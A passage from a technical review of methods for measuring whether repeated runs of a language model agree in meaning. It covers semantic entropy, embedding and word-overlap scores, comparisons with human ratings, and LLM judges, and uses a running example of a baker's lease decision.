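X entails Y, so those two match. Z also entails Y, so those match too. But X and Z contradict each other. The groups then depend on which reply the program happens to process first:

| First reply | Groups | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| X | X and Y together, Z alone | 0.64 |
| Y | all three together | 0 |
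| Z | Y and Z together, X alone | 0.64 |

The strict rule would put each reply in its own group, giving an entropy of 1.10. So the same three replies can count as complete agreement, partial agreement or none, depending on the rule and the order.

One remedy is to treat the replies as a network, link every pair that matches, and count each connected set as a group. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) does this because its language-model judgments may not be transitive. The order of the replies then no longer matters, but X and Z always end up in the same group, and a single vague reply can join any number of conflicting ones. Wright and colleagues added a claim to a group if it matched any member, then used a second algorithm to break up the larger groups. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) processes the most probable answers first, so the order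 is fixed, but it still assumes transitivity.

The effect seems modest when answers are short or clear-cut. Kuhn and colleagues inspected their groups and noticed no problem. A long reply that hedges between two recommendations is more likely to cause problems, because it can match both.

Researchers can avoid the problem by computing the agreement rate directly from the pairs. Two of the three pairs above match, so the rate is 0.67 in any order. Ten runs have 45 pairs to compare, which takes little compute with a small entailment model.

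### How close the groups come to human ones

McCabe and colleagues compared several methods of grouping answers by meaning with a person's groupings. They had GPT-4-turbo write questions with more than one correct short answer, and a person removed duplicates and unsuitable questions, leaving 131. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and a person sorted the answers by meaning.

The table shows results for questions where the person found several meanings. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of answers that the program and the person both grouped together or both kept apart. Normalized mutual information is zero if the program's groups give no information about the person's groups and one if the two sets are identical. The Fowlkes–Mallows index uses only pairs placed together, and combines the share of the program's pairs that the person also made with the share of the person's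 pairs that the program found.

| Method | Pairwise agreement | Normalized mutual information | Fowlkes–Mallows index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Language model (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings, automatic radius | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

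The embedding methods group answers whose vectors lie close together, and the radius sets how close they must be. At the best setting they did about as well as the other two methods, but finding that setting requires human groups to compare with. The entailment model and the language model were nearly tied here. On questions where the person found a single meaning, the entailment model had higher pairwise agreement, 0.89 against 0.80.

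An agreement of 0.85 means the program got 15% of the pairs wrong. If all those errors were splits, a true agreement rate of 0.40 would appear as 0.25, and if all were merges, it would appear as 0.55. Some errors will cancel out, but collecting more runs won't remove the rest. The benchmark also used answers of only a few words, sorted by one person, so we can't tell from it how often two people would disagree. They could disagree often about a page of business advice.

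*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a higher accuracy, about 94%, when language models group short factual answers by meaning. Most of the errors came from putting wordy refusals in separate groups.

### Changing how answers are compared

Most later versions of semantic entropy replace one part of the procedure. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) replaces the entailment model with embeddings. The method turns each question and answer into a vector and divides the vectors into groups, each centered on one actual answer. It tries different numbers of groups and favors groupings that are compact and far apart. It had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and question set, often by a small margin. For one model on trivia questions, it scored 0.796, against 0.791 for semantic entropy, each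 with a standard deviation of 0.02.

The method is hard to apply to open-ended work. The team tuned its two thresholds separately for each model and question set, choosing the values that best predicted which answers were correct. The baker's request has no correct answer, so the thresholds can't be tuned this way. The procedure also splits the answers into at least two groups unless all their vectors are practically identical. Short answers are often identical once the program has removed capitals and articles, but ten long replies with the same recommendation would be worded differently, so they could never form a single group.

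General-purpose embeddings also reflect topic more than the point at issue. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and changed only the key fact, so that each new answer contradicted the original. The average similarity between the two was still 0.91. "Sign the lease" and "don't sign the lease" would presumably also get a high similarity score.

To solve this, they trained an embedding model on sampled answers to factual questions, so that it placed two correct answers close together and a correct and an incorrect one far apart. Substituting it into existing methods improved the AUROC in 120 of 126 settings, and the best version averaged 0.76 against 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. This suggests that how these methods compare answers limits them more than the formula they apply afterwards. But the training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which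 isn't true of open-ended tasks.

### Doing without fixed groups

Other methods keep the comparisons but never assign an answer to a group. Kernel language entropy, as McCabe and colleagues describe it, builds a network of the answers. For each direction of a pair, the link gets a weight of 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. Let W be the matrix of these weights and D the diagonal matrix of each answer's total weight. The method computes

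L = D − W and K = exp(−tL)

where t is a setting that controls how far similarity spreads through the network. It then scales K so that its eigenvalues λᵢ add up to one and takes their entropy, −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ. Because the whole network enters the calculation at once, the order of the answers has no effect, and a doubtful pair changes the result gradually instead of moving an answer from one group to another.

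A related method, from *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025), adds up each answer's similarity to all the answers in the batch. With n answers d₁ to dₙ, a similarity function f and a scale τ, the score is

−(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(dᵢ, dⱼ)/τ)

The score is higher when answers have fewer close neighbors. The paper did not study outputs of several sentences or a paragraph.

McCabe and colleagues ranked 11 methods by how well they detected wrong answers. Kernel language entropy was among the top three, the nearest-neighbor method came sixth, and ordinary semantic entropy fell somewhere between seventh and eleventh. But kernel entropy is harder to interpret. The baker's grouped entropy corresponds to about two and a half equally likely answers, and someone can read the replies in each group, whereas kernel entropy doesn't sort replies into groups.

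Some methods change the sampling instead. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes Semantically Diverse Language Generation as steering a model toward answers that differ in meaning. This may reveal alternatives in fewer runs, but the counts no longer show how often an ordinary user would receive each answer unless the researcher corrects for the steering.

### Predicting the entropy from a single run

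Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one. To avoid this, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to estimate the entropy from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They sampled ten answers to each training question, labeled the semantic entropy as high or low, and trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the hidden state of one answer. On questions from the same set, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. It did nearly as well using the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

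To check what the probe was responding to, the team gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answers to trivia questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its measured entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training had included no such passages. The probe scored highest on a biomedical set because many of the questions were yes-or-no, and recognizing that type of question is enough to predict low entropy.

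Kossen and colleagues also used the probes to predict wrong answers on types of question absent from their training. On these questions, they beat probes trained directly on correctness by 2 to 11 percentage points of AUROC, but did not match methods that sample ten answers. A probe could help someone choose which of a million requests to run repeatedly, but it cannot show what the competing answers are. It also needs access to the model's hidden states, which companies with proprietary models rarely give.

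### Comparing long answers claim by claim

For longer texts, researchers have moved from comparing whole answers to comparing the claims within them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on short biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people. They extracted 150 factual claims and found that 45 were wrong. Regenerating each sentence did not work because the order of the facts could change even when the facts did not. For example, a sentence about someone's family might come back as one about their profession.

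They therefore asked a language model to write six questions for each claim that the claim could answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times in as few words as possible. They computed the entropy of those three answers plus the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions. This detected wrong claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, but it required 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 for a biography of a few sentences. The questions were the main source of error, since some didn't ask about the main point of the claim.

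*IUQ* (2026) also questions the model about each claim and measures uncertainty over the short answers. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) points out that most existing methods cannot directly score a claim inside a long answer, and tests ways of adapting them, including averaging over five questions per claim.

An approach that needs less computation checks each claim in one reply against the full text of the other replies. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared several options on five models and two sets of questions, and recommends this one when both performance and computation matter. This approach avoids the main weakness of two-way entailment, because the other reply has to support the claim but can also contain other details. For ten replies with 12 claims each, it takes 1,080 checks by a small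 model and doesn't require generating new answers.

One reply may make a claim that another neither supports nor contradicts, as when one tells the baker to replace an oven and the other doesn't mention ovens. A researcher interested in conflicting advice should count these omissions separately from contradictions. An entailment model makes this possible because its three labels are entailment, neutral and contradiction.

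Averaging over claims can also hide the most important difference. Suppose each reply to the baker makes 11 points about the accounts that every other reply supports, plus one recommendation, and the recommendations agree in 40% of pairs. The average support is (11 + 0.40)/12, or 95%, so the advice looks almost perfectly consistent. *AGSC* (2026) sorts the parts of an answer into overlapping topics and weights them by how much of the answer each topic takes up, so a recommendation that is a single sentence in a long reply may get little weight. For a request like the baker's, it is better to extract the recommendation from each reply first and group only those.

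## Graded similarity, and how well it matches human judgment

Extracting the recommendation works only when every reply contains one, and many open-ended replies don't. Two replies can also agree on most points and differ on others. A graded measure gives each pair of runs a similarity score instead of labeling them the same or different. The average score over all pairs is the model's consistency on that request. This avoids having to draw a line between same and different, which caused trouble for semantic entropy, but we then have to work out what affects the score and what a value such as 0.85 means.

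### Shared words, matched words and whole-text vectors

The oldest scores count shared words. BLEU, from machine translation, calculates the share of word sequences in one text that also appear in a second text, for each length from one to four words. It combines the four shares in a geometric mean and penalizes the first text if it is shorter than the second. ROUGE, from research on summaries, is a family of similar counts. One version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers designed both scores to compare a system's output with a reference written by a person. To measure consistency, they replace the reference with the output of a second run.

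Word counts miss paraphrases. In an example from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore, the measure their paper introduced, compares words by their vectors in context. A language model such as BERT converts each token into a vector that depends on the words around it, so "bank" gets one vector next to "river" and another next to "loan". The program then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. For texts with token vectors x₁ … xₙ and y₁ … yₘ, all of length one,

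R = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ xᵢ·yⱼ

P = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ xᵢ·yⱼ

F = 2PR / (P + R)

F is the version that most studies report.

A third approach uses an embedding model to turn each whole text into a single vector, and takes the cosine of the angle between two of them:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For vectors of length one, the corrected spread defined earlier equals one minus the average cosine over pairs of runs.

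### Why a reversed decision can score as very similar

Suppose one reply tells the baker "You should sign the new lease for the second shop." The table compares it with two other replies, one that reverses the advice and one that repeats it in different words:

| Second reply | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "You should not sign the new lease for the second shop." | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| "My advice is to renew for five years." | 0 | 0.11 |

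The reply that reverses the first reply's meaning adds one word to it, so ten of its eleven words and eight of its ten two-word sequences match the first reply. The reply that agrees with the first shares only the word "for" with it.

Embeddings handle paraphrases better, but sentences with the opposite meaning still score high. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested nine embedding models on the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight of them rated its negation as more similar to it than a paraphrase that people had scored at 0.96 out of 1. The ninth scored both at 0.95. But across a large set of sentence pairs that people considered nearly equivalent, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation about 77% of the time.

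A single word has less effect on the vector of a longer text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two nearly identical sentences about research grants, each more than 40 words long, with a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the cosine to 0.98.

Some software uses these scores to check that a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited one such check, which approved any rewrite with a cosine above 0.60. The check caught none of 56 edits that changed the meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. A stricter cutoff would not have helped much, because the harmful edits scored between 0.83 and 1.00, while the 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99.

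Frias attributes this to how people write. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it in new words replaces nearly all of them. In the audit's texts, the reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original and the full restatements about 6%. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal overlap, the two best embedding models distinguished them with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. The scores from these models therefore do reflect reversals, but differences in wording usually affect them more. The test sets were small, with ten pairs of each type, and one person labeled them.

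Independent runs seldom differ only by the word "not". If one reply recommends that the baker close the shop and another recommends signing, their reasons will differ too. But both will cover the same accounts, landlord and deadline, probably in a similar format, so the opposite recommendations may lower the similarity score only slightly, just as they barely lowered the average over claims.

### What a raw score means

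Even a measure that put every pair in the right order would need reference points. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected at least 30 replies from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended prompts. They scored pairs of replies with several measures, including one that embeds each sentence separately and looks for its best match in the other reply. The random pairs in the last column mix prompts and models. Converted from distances to similarities, the averages are:

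| Measure | Same model, same prompt | Different models, same prompt | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text embedding | 0.899 | 0.824 | 0.105 |
| Sentence matching | 0.737 | 0.679 | 0.441 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.264 | 0.178 | 0.090 |
| BLEU | 0.163 | 0.061 | 0.008 |

All the figures in the first column describe the same replies, yet one measure gives a similarity of 0.90 and another gives 0.16. Neither figure is wrong, because neither scale has a fixed meaning. The scale also varies between embedding models. For sentence pairs that people rated as dissimilar (between 0 and 0.2), Cao found that most models gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, while one family of models gave cosines between 0.6 and 1.

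BERTScore includes a partial remedy. Zhang and colleagues averaged the score over a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline b, then used it to rescale each raw score s to (s − b)/(1 − b). If b were 0.85, a raw score of 0.94 would become 0.60.

Unrelated texts are a weak baseline for repeated runs, though, because any two replies to one request share a topic. In the table, sharing a prompt is enough for two different models to score 0.82. A researcher studying the baker's request would need at least two more reference points: paraphrases of a single reply, and pairs of replies that give opposite advice. Suppose the paraphrases averaged 0.95, the opposing replies 0.85 and unrelated texts 0.10. A model whose runs averaged 0.90 would look almost perfectly consistent compared with the unrelated texts, but its score would be halfway between those of the paraphrases and the opposing replies.

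In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked the two models 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, 30 times each. The average similarity between replies was 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.968 for Gemini, and they concluded that both chatbots are semantically stable on this subject. But they had rescaled the cosines by adding one and halving, so two texts with a cosine of zero would score 0.5. The original cosines were about 0.86 and 0.94. Without scores for conflicting answers to compare them with, these figures can't show whether any of the 30 replies to a question conflicted on, say, the value of culling whole flocks.

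The same study also put each question in five other ways, each asking for a different style of reasoning. GPT-5 scored 0.962 across these versions, higher than the 0.932 for exact repeats, as if rewording made its answers more alike. The two scores are not comparable. For the repeats, Dalla Pria and colleagues compared single replies. For the rewordings, they first averaged the 30 vectors for each version and then compared the averages, which removes most of the variation between runs. If single replies to one question have an average cosine of c, the averages of two separate batches of n replies have a cosine of about

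nc / [1 + (n − 1)c]

With c = 0.864 and n = 30, this is 0.995, or 0.997 after the rescaling. GPT-5 should have scored about that if the wording had made no difference. It scored 0.962, so the wording made some difference.

### Free-form advice in simulated military crises

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) applied a graded measure to advice with much higher stakes in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, advised the US president during a fictional confrontation with China in the Taiwan Strait. Earlier studies had made models choose from a list of actions, but here the models wrote their advice as a short paragraph.

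The team first grouped replies by two-way entailment, but inconsistency was so high everywhere that they couldn't tell models or scenarios apart. Allowing one-way entailment without contradiction didn't help, because most pairs of replies neither implied nor contradicted each other, as you would expect when each reply makes several separate points. They then switched to one minus the rescaled BERTScore, averaged over all 190 pairs in a batch of 20 runs at temperature 1. Identical texts score 0, and texts with nothing in common score about 1.

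To check the measure, the researchers had GPT-4o mini answer a set of general questions at several lengths and then edit its answers. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, reordering clauses or sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping as much of the structure as possible gave 0.37. Answer length had almost no effect on these three scores, but a fourth edit, adding an irrelevant sentence, affected the score less in longer answers. The researchers treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

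The averages are in the right order, but the threshold is doubtful. The edits that preserved meaning also preserved most of the text, and two independent runs would not share that much wording even if they gave identical advice. The check should have included a free paraphrase. For example, two GPT-3.5 Turbo replies both advised de-escalating through direct contact with the other side while protecting naval personnel, and the second also asked for a ceasefire and negotiations. The pair scored 0.39, slightly more than the average answer whose meaning GPT-4o mini had deliberately changed.

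High scores also reflected real conflicts between replies. In a GPT-4o mini pair that scored 0.72, one reply recommended sending more ships to the region and the other moving the task force away from it. All five models scored well above 0.25 in the opening scenario. GPT-4 was the least consistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent.

GPT-4 became one of the most consistent models when the models instead ranked 19 fixed options, from a diplomatic visit to a full nuclear attack. Its priorities may have varied less than its wording, although ranking a list is also a different task from writing advice.

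The team then compared the effect of rewording a prompt with that of temperature sampling. They wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning and ran each once at temperature zero, so that differences between replies would come from the wording. In all the models tested this way, rewording caused less inconsistency than repeating one prompt at temperature 1. It caused about as much as repeating the prompt at temperature 0.2, except in GPT-4, where it caused less. The claim in the paper's abstract, that rewording can cause more inconsistency than temperature sampling for most of the models, is broader than these results support.

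Larger changes to the prompt had larger effects. When the team varied the crisis, the country that received the advice and whether the model advised or decided, most models became about as inconsistent as they were at temperatures of 0.6 to 0.8. GPT-3.5 Turbo became as inconsistent as it was at 1.2. But these prompts describe different situations, and a sensible adviser might give different advice about Cyprus than about Taiwan. At the default temperature of 1, repeating the question changed the advice more than rephrasing it did. All five models are now old, and this could be different in current ones.

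### Asking people how similar the runs are

Similarity scores may not match what a reader would call similar. Wu and colleagues, who treat consistency as separate from accuracy, argue that human judgment is the standard for whether two responses mean the same thing. Researchers should therefore validate a consistency measure against people's ratings, not against correct answers.

Half of the 100 prompts in Wu and colleagues' user study were reading-comprehension questions from the CoQA dataset, each with a short story. The other half were real requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They excluded coding questions, which participants might not have been able to judge. They assigned each prompt to one of three small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B or Mistral 7B.

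With ten responses to each prompt, there were 4,500 pairs. Many were duplicates, and the paper reports 2,938 distinct pairs in one place and 756 in another. The 2,976 participants, all US residents, each rated five pairs, giving 14,880 ratings. The scale ran from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent), and a 3 meant that the two texts were roughly equivalent but some important information differed or was missing.

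At least five people rated each pair. Wu and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest ratings for each pair and averaged the rest. The remaining ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among all the raters was presumably lower, because dropping the extremes removes the largest disagreements.

The table shows how well four automatic scores matched the ratings of individual pairs. The figures are Spearman correlations, which compare two rank orders. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. USE is the cosine between vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model from 2018.

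| Model | Prompts | BERTScore | BLEU | ROUGE | USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Reading questions | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma | Real requests | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Llama | Reading questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama | Real requests | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mistral | Reading questions | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | Real requests | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
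| All | Both | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The four scores were nearly tied overall, and counting shared words worked about as well as comparing vectors. The type of prompt mattered more. For Gemma and Llama, every score matched human judgments much better on the reading questions than on the real requests. Wu and colleagues did not investigate why, but response length may be part of the reason. Gemma and Llama averaged about 19 tokens per response on the reading questions and 37 to 46 on the real requests, and runs that agree on a short fact from a story will often use the same words. Mistral's responses were the longest on both types of prompt, and it had the lowest correlation in most columns.

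The researchers next calculated each response's average similarity to the other nine for the same prompt. Averaging removes some of the noise in individual pairs, and correlations with human ratings rose. USE was the best existing measure, with a correlation of 0.80 and a mean squared error of 0.02 (a typical error of about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1). Semantic entropy, also tested at this stage, matched human ratings less well.

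Wu and colleagues also built a measure that needs only one response. They calculated 16 statistics from the scores the model assigned to tokens as it wrote, such as the highest entropy at any step, and fitted a linear combination of them to the human ratings. No single statistic beat 0.75, but the combination reached 0.82, about the same as USE. That is impressive for a measure that uses a single response, but the test may have overstated how well it performs. The team seems to have divided the data by response, so the training set would usually have included other responses to the same prompt. The method also requires access to the model's token scores.

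When the researchers averaged again to get one consistency score per prompt, USE and the new combination were still the closest to human ratings. They concluded that none of the automatic measures was close enough to replace human evaluation.

The study is the best evidence available on short replies, but it covers little of what people now use models for. The responses averaged 53 tokens, roughly two sentences, and came from models small enough to run on one graphics card in 2024. The scale also measured overall similarity of meaning, which is not quite what the baker cares about, because two long replies with the same analysis and opposite recommendations might well get a 3.

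### Longer replies and other kinds of text

Qiu and colleagues ran a more recent check with a much stronger embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of replies to open-ended prompts, with three ratings per pair, and judged meaning separately from form. The embedding score correlated at only 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, compared with 0.53 for ROUGE-L and 0.54 for BLEU. Matching the replies sentence by sentence with the same embedding model reached 0.61. One pair had a cosine similarity of 0.85, but annotators gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 2 out of 5 overall.

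These figures are imprecise because they come from only 90 pairs. They also aren't directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, because Qiu and colleagues chose pairs to cover a range of embedding scores and edited some of them to vary the form while keeping the content. Still, the results give no sign that newer embeddings have solved the problem, and they suggest that compressing a long reply into one vector loses information that comparing its parts would keep.

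The scores did even worse on instructors' comments on student essays. *SEFORA* (2026) found that BLEU's correlation with annotators' similarity ratings was below 0.1, and that the correlations for BERTScore and two small embedding models were below 0.3. A large OpenAI embedding model reached 0.67, but only after the researchers prefixed each comment with a phrase explaining what kind of text it was. BLEU's correlations with human ratings therefore range from under 0.1 to 0.84 depending on the material, so a good result on one kind of text is little evidence that a score will work on another.

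The choice of score can also change a study's conclusion. Qiu and colleagues compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. Replies from different models had moved 10% closer together when measured by whole-text embeddings, but about 10% further apart when measured by sentence matching. The results for repeated runs of a single model were more consistent, with 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly showing newer models repeating themselves more closely.

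### What a correlation of 0.80 allows

A correlation of 0.80 is good enough for ranking. If the scores and the ratings follow a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.80 means that the measure puts two randomly chosen items in the same order as people do about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure rises to 87% at a correlation of 0.91, the best in the pair-level table, and falls to 68% at 0.51, the worst. A company with a thousand types of customer request could use such a measure to pick the hundred that look least consistent for people to read.

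Individual comparisons can still be badly wrong. Wu and colleagues list some of the prompts on which USE scores and human ratings differed most. People rated the consistency of responses to "Write a recipe for a unique dessert" at 0.30, and of responses to a request for something about introversion at 0.77. The USE scores were 0.63 and 0.51, which reverses the order.

A rank correlation also doesn't show whether a measure's scores are too high or too low. Suppose people rate four prompts 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for consistency, and an automatic measure gives them 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. The correlation is 1, yet the automatic scores make all four look highly consistent. Similarly, rescaling BERTScore changes every score without changing any ranking. To say that a model is 80% consistent, or consistent enough for some purpose, a researcher must ask people to rate a sample of pairs and work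 out which scores correspond to which ratings. The results from essay comments and chatbot requests suggest repeating this for each new kind of text.

Comparing two models is riskier than comparing two prompts given to one model. On the reading questions, USE had a correlation of 0.91 with human ratings for Llama but 0.53 for Mistral, so the same score may not mean the same thing for both. A model can also score lower than another because its replies are longer or its phrasing varies more, even if it contradicts itself no more often.

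## Asking a model whether two runs are equivalent, and how far the result depends on the judge

Similarity scores change with wording and topic, whether or not these matter for the task. A researcher can instead ask a language model, the judge, whether two runs are equivalent, and state in the prompt which differences matter. The judge can then pick the recommendation out of two pages of advice and ignore the rest. But the result depends on how the researcher words the question and how often the judge is wrong.

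### What the judge sees and what happens to its verdicts

The prompt usually contains the two runs, the equivalence criterion, and an instruction to answer in a form a program can read, such as yes or no. It may also include background material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared individual criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 scientific papers. The judge, GPT-5.4, was given each pair of criticisms together with the paper, because two criticisms can look alike until the reader knows which figure or equation each refers to.

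A judge can also read more than two runs at once. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), the judge read lists of five responses and gave each list a single score based on how the responses grouped by meaning. Two annotators scored 100 of these lists and settled their differences by discussion. The judge's score equaled theirs on 66% of the lists and was within one point on 91%.

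When the judge compares runs in pairs, a program has to combine the verdicts. For ten runs, it can calculate the agreement rate from all 45 pairs, or compare every run with one reference run, which needs only nine verdicts. It can also sort the runs into groups, but this has the same problems of order and transitivity described earlier for semantic entropy.

### The question determines the answer

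Suppose one reply tells the baker to sign the five-year lease because weekday sales are rising. Another advises asking the landlord for one more year and deciding then. The table shows how a judge should answer three reasonable questions about this pair, and what each question would give for all ten runs:

| Question | This pair | Agreement rate, ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Do the replies mean the same? | No | about 0 |
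| Do they make the same recommendation? | No | 0.40 |
| Would the second shop still be open in six months? | Yes | 0.53 |

The first rate is about zero because long replies rarely match in full, as with two-way entailment. The last rate counts A and C as the same. The judge made no mistakes in any of the three cases.

Kim and colleagues' data show the same effect. They compared 4,329 pairs of criticisms, each pair written by two different AI models about the same paper. About 41% of the pairs concerned the same part of the paper, 21% also made the same criticism of it, and 3% also relied on the same evidence. The data don't cover repeated runs of one model, but researchers studying repeated runs must also choose how closely two outputs have to match to count as equivalent.

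A criterion for equivalence can suit one purpose and not another. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treated two outputs as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names counted as equivalent. This criterion is sensible for measuring variety, but in the baker's case it might count two replies that both recommend signing as different because they give different useful reasons.

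People can apply this criterion, but software does not reliably reproduce their decisions. Zhang and colleagues labeled 1,100 pairs by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It matched their labels on 79 of the other 100. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports 78% for a second classifier trained on the same labels, and lower accuracy for GPT-4o and o1-mini acting as judges.

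Newer judges do better, at least on a narrower question. Kim and colleagues asked six judges whether the two criticisms in each of 164 hand-labeled pairs had the same target and substance. The judges were right on 89% to 93% of the pairs, compared with 77% and 81% for two embedding models. The pairs may have been easier than average, because the "different" ones came from criticisms that experts had identified as unique.

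Even a narrow question leaves borderline cases. A reply that recommends signing only if the baker can leave after a year could count as A or C. Unless the prompt specifies which, each judge will apply its own rule, perhaps a different one from pair to pair.

### The trajectory equivalence rate

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, used a judge to compare whole trajectories. A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's actions, tool calls and messages in one run. Many of their tasks came from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company, and can change bookings, orders or settings. For each task they recorded one reference run at temperature zero and three more at 0.7. Their trajectory equivalence rate is the share of the additional runs that the judge considers equivalent to the reference:

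TER = (1/m) Σⱼ 1[F ≡ F̃ⱼ]

Here F is the reference run, F̃ⱼ is one of the m additional runs, and 1[…] equals 1 if the judge classifies the two as equivalent and 0 if not. With m = 3, a task's score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

TER will probably be higher than the agreement rate among the sampled runs, because its reference is a run at temperature zero, which will usually give one of the model's more common answers. If one of the baker's A replies is the reference, five of the other nine replies match it, a rate of 0.56. With a B reply as the reference, the rate is 0.22, and with the C reply it is 0. The agreement rate is the average over all ten possible references, 0.40.

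The judge was Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, also at temperature zero. It saw both transcripts, including the details of each tool call, but not the hidden task instructions or the benchmark's score. The prompt asks whether the two runs had the same net outcome, not whether either was correct. Changes that the agent later reversed, extra lookups, and a different order of steps don't count as differences. If the customer asked for several things, every part must match. Two runs that both left the request unresolved are equivalent only if they ended the same way, for example by refusing for the same reason.

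Judging cost about $0.002 per task. Nearly all the expense of the method lies in running the agent three more times.

### Checking the judge against a database

The airline and shop tasks each have a correct final database state, which Bouchard and Chauhan used to test the judge. A pair of runs is equivalent if both reach the correct state and not equivalent if only one does. This gave 1,365 pairs with a known answer. The judge was right about 88% of the pairs it labeled equivalent (its precision), and it identified 93% of the pairs that were equivalent (its recall).

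Those are good results, but they cover only some of the pairs. When both runs end in a wrong state, the check can't show whether they ended in the same one, so Bouchard and Chauhan excluded these pairs. That left about 45% of the 2,460 pairs (five agents, 164 tasks and three comparisons per task) unchecked. The database also doesn't record what the agent told the customer.

A precision of 88% means that 12% of the pairs the judge called equivalent were actually different. The share of different pairs that it wrongly accepted also depends on how common each kind of pair was. That share would be 13% if equivalent and different pairs were equally common, and 25% if equivalent pairs were twice as common. Another breakdown in the paper gives a rough estimate. Across all three types of company, the judge called 95% of pairs equivalent when both runs had succeeded, and 22% when only one had.

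Bouchard and Chauhan then judged the airline pairs again with Gemini Flash, a larger model. The two judges agreed on 91% of the pairs. Across the five agents, TER's AUROC for predicting whether the reference run succeeded changed by 0.021 on average and by at most 0.062.

So the choice between these two judges hardly affects how TER ranks tasks, but it could affect the level of TER. If the larger judge were more lenient on all the disputed pairs, average TER would rise by nine percentage points, while the AUROC might barely change. Both judges are Gemini models and may share errors that switching between Gemini models can't reveal.

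Truly open-ended tasks pose a larger difficulty because they have no such database. Ten replies to the baker change no records, so a researcher can check the judge's verdicts only against those of people who have read the same pairs.

### What judge errors do to the agreement rate

Let r be the chance that the judge recognizes an equivalent pair, and f the chance that it calls a different pair equivalent. The pairs it calls equivalent include a share r of those that are and a share f of those that aren't, so

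observed agreement = r × true agreement + f × (1 − true agreement)

The baker's true agreement rate is 0.40, so a balanced judge with r = 0.90 and f = 0.10 would give a rate of 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42 on average. A lenient judge with r = 0.95 and f = 0.30 would give 0.38 + 0.18 = 0.56. The lenient judge correctly labels more of the equivalent pairs, but its result is much further from the true rate.

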